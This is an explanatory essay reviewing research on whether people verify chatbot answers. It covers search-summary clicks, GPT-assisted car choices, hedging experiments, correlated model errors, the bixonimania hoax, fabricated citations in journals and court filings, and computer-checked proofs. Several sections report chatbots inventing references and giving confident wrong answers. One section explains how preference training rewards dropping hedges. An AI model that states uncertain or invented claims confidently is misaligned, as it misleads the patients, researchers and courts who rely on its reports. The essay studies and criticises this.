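Browsing records don't show whether the summary was wrong or whether the person believed it. Someone who looks up the boiling point of ethanol, reads the right figure and closes the browser has used the summary well.

When a search page has no summary, people click mainly to get an answer. If a summary has already given them one, a click is more likely to be a way of checking it or learning more. The 15% and the 8% therefore measure partly different things, so the drop in clicks doesn't show that people check less. Nobody knows how many of the clicks in either group were checks.

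People can also check in ways that Pew didn't count as a click. A British patient who reads a summary and then types the NHS website's address has looked for a better source, but Pew would record her as having left Google for a different site.

People who caught every error could still have a low click rate. Suppose one summary in ten is wrong, and people open a page only when the summary is wrong. They would click 10% of the time, close to the 9% that Pew found when both kinds of link are added together. The same 9% could come from people who click at random and miss nine-tenths of the errors. To tell these two groups apart, researchers have to know which summaries were wrong.

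### Choosing a car with a language model

In spring 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 Americans to imagine running a delivery service and to choose between two SUVs in each of five tasks (*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025). The better SUV was the one with more cargo space, with the back seats folded down, relative to its length. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either an ordinary search engine, which returned links, or a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no sources. Participants had to search at least once before each choice.

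The first four tasks involved popular vehicles that GPT-3.5 usually got right. The last task included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give its cargo space with the seats up, which made the vehicle with the most space appear to have the least.

| | Search engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Searches per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Complexity of a search (up to 5) | 1.8 | 3.4 |
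| Right choice, first four tasks | 92% | 95% |
| Right choice, last task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience (out of 5) | 3.1 | 4.4 |

The complexity score counted the vehicles, measurements and calculations in a single search. People using the search engine tended to look up one vehicle at a time, while people using the language model often asked it to make the whole comparison. The language model users took half as long and did just as well, except when the model made a mistake.

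On the last task, 27 of the 51 people with the language model received wrong information and all chose the wrong vehicle, while the 24 who received accurate information all chose the right one. Nobody who got a wrong answer asked again. Afterwards, the two groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

The answers people got depended on how they asked. Of the 30 people who searched only once, 23 got a wrong answer, mostly after pasting in the question unchanged. The seven who got a right answer tended to put the question in their own words. All 11 people who asked four or more questions got accurate answers, because their smaller questions happened to be ones the tool could answer, not because they were suspicious of it. Like these searchers, the patients who typed different versions of the liver question into Google had no way of knowing that their wording determined what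 they saw.

Accepting every wrong answer is worse than the result in Shaw and Nave's puzzle study, where people rejected about a fifth of the wrong answers. But the puzzle solvers could check an answer by adding two prices. Few people know the cargo space of a 4Runner, and those using a tool without links had nothing to compare the answer with. They could have asked about each measurement separately, but they had no particular reason to.

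Whether they were wise to rely on the tool depends on how common such mistakes are. In the experiment, mistakes affected one task in five, and at that rate people using the language model would be right about 86% of the time, against 92% with the search engine. If mistakes affected only one task in twenty, both groups would be right about 92% or 93% of the time, and the language model would save nearly two minutes per decision. That would make it a good choice for someone choosing a van, but for a question about liver disease, the kind of mistake matters as well as the number.

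### Colour-coded confidence

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tried to help people notice the mistakes. The 120 participants completed three similar tasks, all with a tool built on the older GPT-3, which let the researchers see the probability the model had assigned to each number it wrote. One group saw numbers with a probability of 50% or less highlighted in red and the rest in green, another saw only the red highlighting, and a control group saw plain text.

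All three groups did well on the first two tasks, where the tool was mostly right. On the third, where the tool's first answer was usually wrong, 26% of the control group chose the right vehicle, compared with 58% of those who saw both colours and 53% of those who saw only red. The highlighting did not reliably change how people rated the tool.

The coloured highlighting worked because people searched again. Among those who saw it and began by asking for the whole comparison, 5 of 24 made a useful follow-up search on the second task, when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, when it was wrong. In the control group, only 2 of the 19 people who began the same way followed up on either task. The highlighting therefore made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, as well as more cautious.

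A needless check also does less harm than a needless rejection. Someone who asked again about a right answer and got the same numbers lost only a little time and still had the right answer. People can therefore check many more right answers than they could reject and be no worse off.

However, the researchers had made checking more effective than usual. They gave GPT-3 the true measurements for every search except the first one on the third task, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. Asking an ordinary chatbot again may produce the same mistake. The red numbers also marked real errors more reliably than a model's confidence normally would.

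Even the groups with colour highlighting did only slightly better than chance, choosing the right vehicle 58% and 53% of the time when guessing would give 50%. The control group scored 26%, so the main effect of the highlighting was to undo most of the harm from the wrong answer.

### Who checks

Today's search pages make answers easier to check than these tools did, because the links are next to the answer. Yet Yazan and colleagues found that people accepted wrong answers even when they were free to look elsewhere. To make sure participants had read the chatbot's answer, the researchers made them wait ten seconds before moving on and asked which option it had chosen. A browser extension recorded the pages participants visited, which is better evidence of checking than asking them afterwards.

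Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots, including how much they trusted them, rather than on the answer itself. This is a poor way to catch errors, because people who check everything spend time on correct answers, people who check nothing miss every wrong one, and neither habit makes people better at telling which answers are wrong. People who knew more about chatbots did get more questions right when the chatbot was wrong.

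The experiment also compared a warm, friendly chatbot with a neutral one, giving each to half the participants. When the answer was wrong, people agreed with the warm chatbot more often. People who are unsure of an answer may find it a little harder to disagree with a friendly chatbot. One question, for example, asked which single man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, and the wrong one was the *Anopheles* mosquito.

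People who checked answers with another AI source were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. The researchers didn't assign people to either method, so the two groups may have differed in skill or looked up different questions. The comparison also favoured AI because the researchers had planted the wrong answers. A second chatbot was unlikely to repeat these, whereas it might repeat another chatbot's genuine mistakes.

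Yazan and colleagues cite five earlier experiments in which people who used ordinary online search to look up false or misleading news stories became 18% to 22% more likely to rate them as true. Someone who looks up an unfamiliar false story may mostly find the websites that spread it.

The participants also had little reason to make an effort, since they earned 10 pence per answer, right or wrong. Someone with a worrying blood test has a better reason to check, so surveys about people's own health questions are a useful comparison. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Hye Sun Yun and Timothy Bickmore surveyed 297 people, of whom 63 had used a chatbot for health information. Only 19% of those 63 had cross-checked what it told them. But respondents were also less likely to have followed information from a chatbot than information they found elsewhere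 online.

Nineteen percent of 63 is only about 12 people, so the true rate among similar users could easily be anywhere from 11% to 30%. The 19% is also well below the 38% of users in Ryser and colleagues' survey who claimed to check every answer, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on who is asked and how.

The low rate at which people followed the answers still matters, because it shows that people who don't check an answer haven't necessarily accepted it. Some may have asked out of curiosity, with no decision to make, and others may have doubted the answer and done nothing. If the answer was right and the doubters needed to act on it, they relied on the chatbot too little, but their survey responses would look the same as those of people who believed the answer without checking it.

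## How unchecked errors spread

Checking an answer takes time, so a user who skips it may be making a sensible choice. It is worth her while to check only if

error rate × chance of catching the error × harm > cost of checking

Suppose an undetected mistake would do a user 100 units of harm, and checking would take 2 units of effort and catch 90% of mistakes. The table compares two chatbots.

| | Wrong 5% of the time | Wrong 1% of the time |
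|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of checking | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Cost of checking | 2 | 2 |
| What she does | Checks | Doesn't check |
| Answers with an undetected error | 0.5% | 1% |
| Her average cost per answer | 2.5 | 1 |

With the better chatbot she stops checking, and twice as many errors get past her. She is still better off, because she loses only 1, whereas with the worse chatbot she spent 2 on every check and lost another 0.5 on average to the errors she missed.

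The user stops checking answers when the chatbot's error rate falls below about 2.2%. At that point, the share of answers containing an error she misses jumps from about 0.2% to 2.2%. A chatbot she doesn't check has to be wrong less than 0.5% of the time to leave fewer undetected errors than one she checks that is wrong 5% of the time.

People don't calculate whether checking an answer is worthwhile. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, how much people checked depended on what they already thought of chatbots, and users seldom find out the right answer often enough to know the error rate. But better chatbots can still lead people to check less, because they notice fewer mistakes. The mistakes that remain may also be harder to spot. If the chance of catching one drops from 90% to 50%, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to 4%.

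So far she bears all the harm herself. Now suppose she posts the 1% chatbot's answer in a parents' group, where nine other people act on it and a mistake would harm each of them as much as her. If she doesn't check the answer, the ten of them lose 10 units on average. If she does, they lose 3, with 2 from her effort and 1 from mistakes she misses. But she herself loses only 1 unit if she doesn't check and 2.1 if she does. Not checking therefore leaves her 1.1 units better off and the others 8.1 worse off. The others have no more reason to check than she had, and may assume that she already did.

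### A thousand people and one source

The number of people who believe something is usually some evidence for it, as the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in the eighteenth century. Suppose 1,001 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each independently has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be wrong less than one time in a billion, because the individual mistakes nearly always cancel out. If all 1,001 instead copy a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, each person is right much more often, but they are all wrong together one time in ten.

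Even if only 200 of the 1,001 people copy the chatbot and the other 801 think for themselves, the majority is still wrong about 9% of the time. When the chatbot is wrong, the 801 give about 481 right answers on average, but a majority needs 501.

Real people's mistakes are not independent either, and on some questions most people are wrong. Only 19% of the students who tried out Jones and colleagues' riddle about the rock and the canoe got it right. A vote among 1,001 such students would almost certainly give the wrong answer, and copying a good chatbot would improve greatly on that. Copying does the most damage on questions where people's own knowledge is imperfect but varied, because a vote would have worked there.

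A person can also count the same evidence twice. Suppose a magazine article makes the woman with the wine 75% sure that it is good for her heart, and a chatbot then agrees. She should now be 90% sure if the chatbot's answer is independent evidence as strong as the article, but still only 75% sure if it rests on the same studies. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make someone less accurate if she ignores this overlap, because she then has more shared evidence to count twice.

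Kong and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. People helped by GPT-4o would have been more accurate if they had copied its answers. The overlap between what people and the AIs knew was fairly small, so the researchers could not measure well how far people allowed for it. In their model, people who ignore this overlap count the shared information twice, and giving the AI too little weight can partly offset that error. A person who corrects only one of the two errors may therefore become less accurate.

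### Whether a second chatbot helps

Asking another company's chatbot for a second opinion may not expose an error, because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Among 349 models answering questions with more options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

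Models from the same company shared more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so even independent test-takers who both answered wrongly would pick the same option more than a third of the time. Good models will also agree on a correct answer that the answer key mistakenly marks as wrong. But the figures are too high for a user to treat two chatbots as independent sources.

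Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time on questions with four options. If their mistakes are independent and random, an answer they agree on is wrong only about 0.4% of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60% of the time. An answer they agree on is then wrong about 3.4% of the time. That is still much better than the 10% error rate of one chatbot alone, so the second opinion is worth having, but it is about eight times the error rate a user would expect from independent sources.

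Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found that models' errors matched even more closely in forecasts. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions about events whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly. Spiro cites figures of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

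The 0.77 probably overstates how alike the models are. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, so when something unlikely happens, all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction. If two forecasters gave every event a 30% chance for different reasons, their errors would still have a correlation of 1.

Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. The questions came from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, and 179 of them were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next few months, the human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected as people learned more about what was going to happen. This is weak evidence that people weren't copying the models, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, and it compared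 forecasts from just before the launch with those from early 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long. Metaculus forecasters were also more accurate than the models, so they had little to gain from copying.

### The invented eye disease

In one well-documented case, a false claim spread from the web to chatbots and into a medical journal. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition called bixonimania to see whether language models would filter it out. In early 2024, her team began publishing blog posts and preprints (research papers posted without expert review) that blamed the condition on blue light from screens.

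The team left plenty of clues that the papers were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The team also thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, credited funding to the Lord of the Rings, and stated in at least one paper that the whole paper was made up.

By April 2024 several chatbots were repeating the claim. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "intriguing and relatively rare", Google's Gemini said too much blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Smithsonian magazine takes these replies from a report in Nature. Some were responses to questions that named bixonimania, but others were responses to questions that only described discoloured eyelids and mentioned blue light. The second kind is more worrying, because a patient could get that answer without having heard of the disease.

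The error then reached a journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra), published in Cureus in November 2024, is a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. It calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and says research on the mechanism is under way. Its fourth reference is one of the fake preprints, whose title includes the phrase "An RCT with an r-BS design".

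The false sentence supported one of the paper's real findings. Banchhor and colleagues found that patients with darker circles reported more screen time, averaging 6.6 hours for severe cases and 3.1 for mild ones. These patients may look at screens more because they sleep badly, among other possible reasons, but a disease caused by blue light would make screens look like the cause of the dark circles.

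Cureus withdrew the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (2026), mentions three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and says the editors no longer trust the work's accuracy or origin. The three researchers disagreed with the decision.

Nobody has documented that chatbots misled the researchers. The notice doesn't mention AI, and the researchers could have got the reference from a chatbot, or found the preprint through an ordinary search and not read it. The preprint's number also suggests that the server posted it in May 2024, so the chatbots' answers in April probably came from the blog posts or the other preprint. The record shows that chatbots and a journal both accepted the same invented disease, and that neither the researchers nor the reviewers checked a reference that would have revealed the joke within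 a minute.

The test was also unusually hard for the chatbots in that nobody else had written about bixonimania, so the only available sources described it as real. For a real disease, genuine sources would far outnumber a few fake papers. The hoax now has a Wikipedia page, which gives chatbots a source that contradicts the fake papers.

### References to papers that don't exist

Unlike the bixonimania papers, some of the papers that chatbots cite don't exist. The chatbots invent the references, complete with authors, a title and a journal. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched for invented references in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in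 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in January and February 2026. The researchers found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the rate was highest in review articles, which doctors read for a summary of the evidence.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in papers from several fields. They measured the share of titles they could not find in any database, then subtracted the share from before ChatGPT to allow for typing errors and obscure works. They estimate that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most of the affected papers had only a few, so a handful of careless authors can't explain the rise.

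*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) presents the two audits as evidence of the same problem, but their counts differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate that biomedical papers in August 2025 contained about 14 invented references per 100 papers. The Lancet audit's figure for the end of that year was about half a reference per 100 papers, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. Practical Neurology reports that the Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, a catalogue number that an invented paper would often lack, and did not estimate how many cases it missed. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high if real but hard-to-find sources have also become more common. The scale is therefore uncertain, but both audits show the number rising.

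Neither audit could show that a chatbot produced any particular reference, and fraudulent companies that sell papers also invent references. However, Zhao and colleagues found more invented references in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use, and the rise began only after chatbots became common.

Expertise in language models doesn't seem to keep invented references out of papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at the main language-technology conferences of 2024 and 2025, half of them at a single conference in late 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports three confirmed invented references at the main American conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026. In that study, only 30 of 464 suspicious references across several conferences and journals met the researchers'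 standard of proof.

An author can copy an invented reference from a chatbot into a manuscript, and it can reach a journal without anyone looking it up. On arXiv, a website where researchers post preprints, moderators reject some manuscripts for poor quality, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references get through. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published versions.

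The last stage makes later checks less reliable. Google Scholar, a search engine for academic work, creates entries for works that other papers cite, even when it has no copy of them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries for papers that appear never to have existed. An author who searches for one of these titles to check it may now find an entry, apparently cited by several colleagues, that came from the original mistake. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Topaz said that other papers already cite some of the invented works his team found, and that 18 of the 30 references in one paper were fake.

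As in the example of the parents' group, when an author saves a minute by not looking up a reference, most of the harm falls on others, here the doctors and researchers who rely on the paper. Few authors face any consequences, since 98.4% of the papers Topaz's team flagged had not been corrected when he spoke to ThePrint.

### Court filings

In court, the other side's lawyers have a reason to look up every case, and the judge can punish anyone who submits an invented one. In 2023 a federal judge in New York penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of such decisions called *AI Hallucination Cases*. He says it mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material, so it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed.

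*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. There were 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The decline may shrink as the fourth quarter ends and Charlotin finds more decisions. He credits most of the decline to better AI models and tools, and thinks there are not many cases, all things considered.

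Better models can't fully explain the difference between courts and science, since researchers have access to the same models. The chance of being caught probably matters too. However, the figures cover different periods, and invented references in science may also have begun to fall since early 2026. It would be hard to separate the two causes without knowing how many lawyers now check their citations.

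*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the people in the database were representing themselves. They have a lot to lose from citing an invented case, but they may not know where to check whether a case is real. The Free Law Project, which published the article, offers free tools that make it easier for them to check citations against court records.

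Even professionals with easy access to legal databases sometimes rely on unchecked AI answers. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian on a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case to the High Court in London. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search. Two judges called her explanation of how she came to rely on it "unsatisfactory".

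### A check that costs almost nothing

Mathematicians have a much stronger check for some of their work, because a computer can verify proofs written as code. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the papers came with such code.

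A program such as Lean checks a proof written as code one step at a time and accepts it only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It rejects a proof with a sign error that breaks the argument, however confidently the surrounding prose is written. The reader still has to check that the statement in the code is the theorem she cares about, but this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

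In the inequality at the start of this section, the program reduces the effort of checking to almost zero and raises the chance of catching an invalid step to almost 100%. If the effort of a check falls from 2 to 0.01, the check is worth making even when only one proof in 5,000 is wrong. The program also doesn't rely on the model that wrote the proof, so it won't repeat the model's mistakes, as a second chatbot might. Anyone can rerun it instead of trusting the person who ran it first.

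The other 55% of the manuscripts need human readers. Three withdrawals in a day show that OpenAI corrected some errors quickly, but not how many remain in papers that nobody has yet read closely.

Some health and science questions allow a check of a similar kind, but it usually settles only part of the question.

| Question | Independent check | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the study the chatbot cites exist? | Find the paper itself | Whether it supports the claim |
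| How many millilitres contain 250 mg of a medicine? | Read the strength on the label and redo the sum | Whether 250 mg is the right dose |
| Is it safe to take these two drugs together? | Ask a pharmacist or use an official drug guide | Whether this patient has other risks |
| Is this sore throat a strep infection? | Take a throat swab | Whether the result is a false positive or negative |
| Does a new drug lower blood pressure? | Run a randomised trial, then have another team repeat it | How well it works for one patient |
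| Is moderate drinking good for the heart? | No single decisive test so far | Most of the question |

The sum in the second row comes closest to a computer-checked proof, because anyone can repeat it and get a definite result. Zhao and colleagues consider references among the easiest things to verify, because a paper either exists or doesn't, and catalogues of papers are already available. They note that no comparable index exists for factual claims in a doctor's notes. They consider it much harder to detect when a real paper doesn't support the claim it is cited for. This mismatch was the usual problem in the Google summaries that Xu and colleagues examined.

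A patient can't run a drug trial herself. Somebody else has to pay for the trial once, and then millions of people can use the result. When a chatbot reports that result correctly, it makes sense to defer to it, because others have already done the checking.

There is no such result to pass on for the question about wine. The studies that favour light drinking may all share one mistake, counting people who gave up alcohol because of illness as non-drinkers. A hundred of these studies could all be wrong, like the 1,001 people who copied one source. More studies of the same design would not help much, and neither would a second chatbot that had learned from them. A study with different weaknesses would help more, such as one that compares people with and without inherited genes that make drinking unpleasant.

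## How wording, explanations and sources change what people accept

Someone who can't check an answer independently has to judge it by how it reads, including how sure it sounds, how much it explains and whether it names its sources. Researchers have varied these features in experiments. To evaluate a feature, we need to know both how often people accept wrong answers when it is present and how often they accept right ones. A warning that lowers both rates by the same amount makes people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

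### What a model knows and what readers think it knows

When a language model answers a multiple-choice question, it assigns each option a probability that users don't normally see. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared these probabilities with people's estimates of the chance that the model's answer was right. They gave exam questions to GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and trivia questions to a small version of GPT-4o, and had each model explain its answers. In two experiments, 301 people each read 40 explanations and gave an estimate for each answer.

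Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 80% confident in five answers, and four of those are right. It is 40% confident in the other five, and two are right. Its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels, so its calibration error is zero. A reader finds all ten explanations equally convincing and gives each answer an 85% chance of being right. Only 60% are right, so her calibration error is 25 points. The calibration gap is the difference between the two errors, which is also 25 points here.

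The researchers measure discrimination by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. The model in this example scores 0.71. The reader gave every answer the same chance of being right, so she scores 0.50, no better than guessing, and the discrimination gap is 0.21. If someone tells her that only 60% of the answers are right, she can close the calibration gap by giving each a 60% chance, but the discrimination gap will stay at 0.21.

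In the first experiment, the models' confidence scored about 0.75 for the exam questions and 0.78 for the trivia, while readers scored between 0.59 and 0.60. Readers also overestimated the accuracy of the exam answers. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' calibration error was about 29 points, and people who considered themselves knowledgeable did no better than the rest.

The choice of questions partly explains the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the range of the models' confidence, so many were hard for the models, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. Someone who knew how well GPT-3.5 does on ordinary exam questions would have seemed overconfident in its answers here. The discrimination gap is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on people's general opinion of chatbots.

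In the second experiment, the researchers varied how long GPT-3.5's explanations were and how sure they sounded. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right from wrong, with a discrimination score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for none. The researchers suggest that readers used length as a quick sign of quality. That may work fairly well with people, who tend to say less about things they don't know, but a language model can write a long explanation for a right or wrong answer.

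People responded sensibly to the wording. They had least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure", more in "somewhat sure" and most in "sure". To simulate a chatbot whose wording matched the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the trials in which the two happened to match. Both gaps narrowed, but nobody actually used a chatbot that worked this way.

The matched wording did not help people answer the exam questions either. Across all the exam experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions, so people who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one.

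### "I'm not sure, but…"

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Three groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, half of them wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but…").

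| Group | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with right answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no hedges | 67% | 89% | 64% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 52% | 90% | 73% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 60% | 89% | 68% |
| No AI | 35% | 78% | 74% |

The last row shows how often people reached the same answer without seeing it. First-person hedges reliably raised overall accuracy, while the smaller gain from impersonal hedges could be due to chance. The split between wrong and right answers is less certain because it comes from an exploratory analysis.

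The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others. The hedges probably helped by prompting people to search the internet themselves. People reported doing so for 34% of the answers with a first-person hedge and 23% of the other answers in that group. The group without AI, who nearly always searched, got 74% right, while the AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people search would have helped. The experiment is good early evidence that wording changes behaviour, but weak evidence that the same hedge would help with a much better chatbot.

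People also interpreted the two hedges differently. When Kim and colleagues asked why the AI expressed uncertainty, 21% of the first-person group mentioned the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often mentioned conflicting information or the difficulty of the question. For the woman with the wine, "it's unclear" would describe the research fairly, while "I'm not sure" might suggest that a better chatbot would know.

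### Hedges on the wrong answers

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested whether it matters which answers an AI hedges. In their task, a person who can't see the board describes a puzzle piece, and the AI, GPT-4.1, picks one that seems to match. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges and said whether they would accept each move, undo it, ask the AI to explain or give a clearer instruction. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time.

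| The AI's message | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted right moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original, often vague | 78% | 79% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| Description, plus hedges on about half the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| Description, plus hedges when the model was unsure | 50% | 60% |

The hedges in the third row worked well, but the researchers had used the correct answers to place them, which no chatbot could do. In the last row, they instead used the model's own stated uncertainty, which was no better than chance at identifying which of these moves were wrong. People therefore became less willing to accept both right and wrong moves, and their acceptance of right moves fell more.

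First-person hedges raised accuracy in the medical experiment, although Poelitz and colleagues describe it as one in which hedges lowered reliance without improving accuracy. In both experiments, hedges appeared on wrong answers no more often than chance would predict, yet they helped in the medical experiment and did harm in the puzzle experiment. The most likely reason is that the medical participants could look up the answer, while the puzzle participants had only the AI's message.

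The precise description lowered acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and barely lowered acceptance of right ones. It worked because the participants knew which piece the person wanted. If she had asked for a pink spiral and the AI described a blue one, they could see the mistake. A description of a drug's effects doesn't help a patient spot a mistake unless she already knows something to compare it with.

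### Why chatbots seldom hedge

Developers may have discouraged hedging without intending to. In a common form of training, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. If the scores are a and b, the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer is

1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The developers then train the chatbot to write answers with high scores. Suppose two answers are identical except that one begins with "I think", and people choose the one without it 60% of the time. To predict this, the second model has to score the answer without "I think" about 0.41 higher. The chatbot can then raise its score by leaving out "I think", whether the answer is right or wrong. Raters could prevent this if they recognised confident mistakes and penalised them.

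Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found a bias against uncertain text in human preference data used for training. They also found that publicly available models were reluctant to express uncertainty even when they were wrong. When told to express their confidence, the models were overconfident, and on average 47% of their confident answers were wrong. The bias adds to the effect of tests that give no credit for "I don't know".

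Some 2026 models still hedge too little. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five models and found that 75% of their wrong answers carried no hedge. The researchers asked each of 142 factual questions twice, once in full and once with the key detail missing, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" When the detail was missing, the models asked for it or declined to answer about a third of the time. Otherwise they guessed, and they hedged the wrong guesses about as often as their other wrong answers.

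The models did hedge wrong answers more often than right ones, 25% against 11%. They were wrong on about 44% of the questions they tried to answer, so a user who is right half the time on her own would benefit from rejecting every hedged answer and using her own answer instead. Doing the same with a chatbot that errs one time in ten would not help her.

The 75% may overstate the problem. Sadi and colleagues instructed the models to answer concisely, which discourages hedging, and did not count words such as "likely" as hedges. They tested models that anyone can download, which did little or no reasoning before answering and are weaker than the best commercial models. Gemma 4, Google's newer model, left 61% of its wrong answers unhedged, compared with 81% for Gemma 3. But when Poelitz and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, a commercial model, it asked for clarification on only 6% of turns, although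 about a third of its moves were wrong.

Companies may also have a commercial reason to avoid hedges. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to use the system again at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. Impersonal hedges did not have this effect.

### Explanations, links and contradictions

Sunnie Kim, who led the medical experiment, also led a later one on explanations and sources, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). In it, 308 people answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three links. Participants didn't learn the correct answers until the end.

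| Theta's answer | Accepted when wrong | Accepted when right | Correct overall | Correct overall if Theta erred one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78% | 67% | 45% | 63% |
| With explanation | 83% | 78% | 48% | 72% |
| With links | 68% | 73% | 53% | 69% |
| With both | 77% | 80% | 52% | 74% |

The researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, so people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones when the answers came without explanations or links. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Only links clearly helped people tell the two apart, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering it for wrong ones.

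The last column is a projection that assumes people would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers from a more accurate AI. If so, explanations alone would help more than links alone. Explanations lead people to accept more wrong answers but also to reject fewer right ones, so with a good chatbot they would prevent more mistakes than they cause. Adding links to an explanation helps at either error rate.

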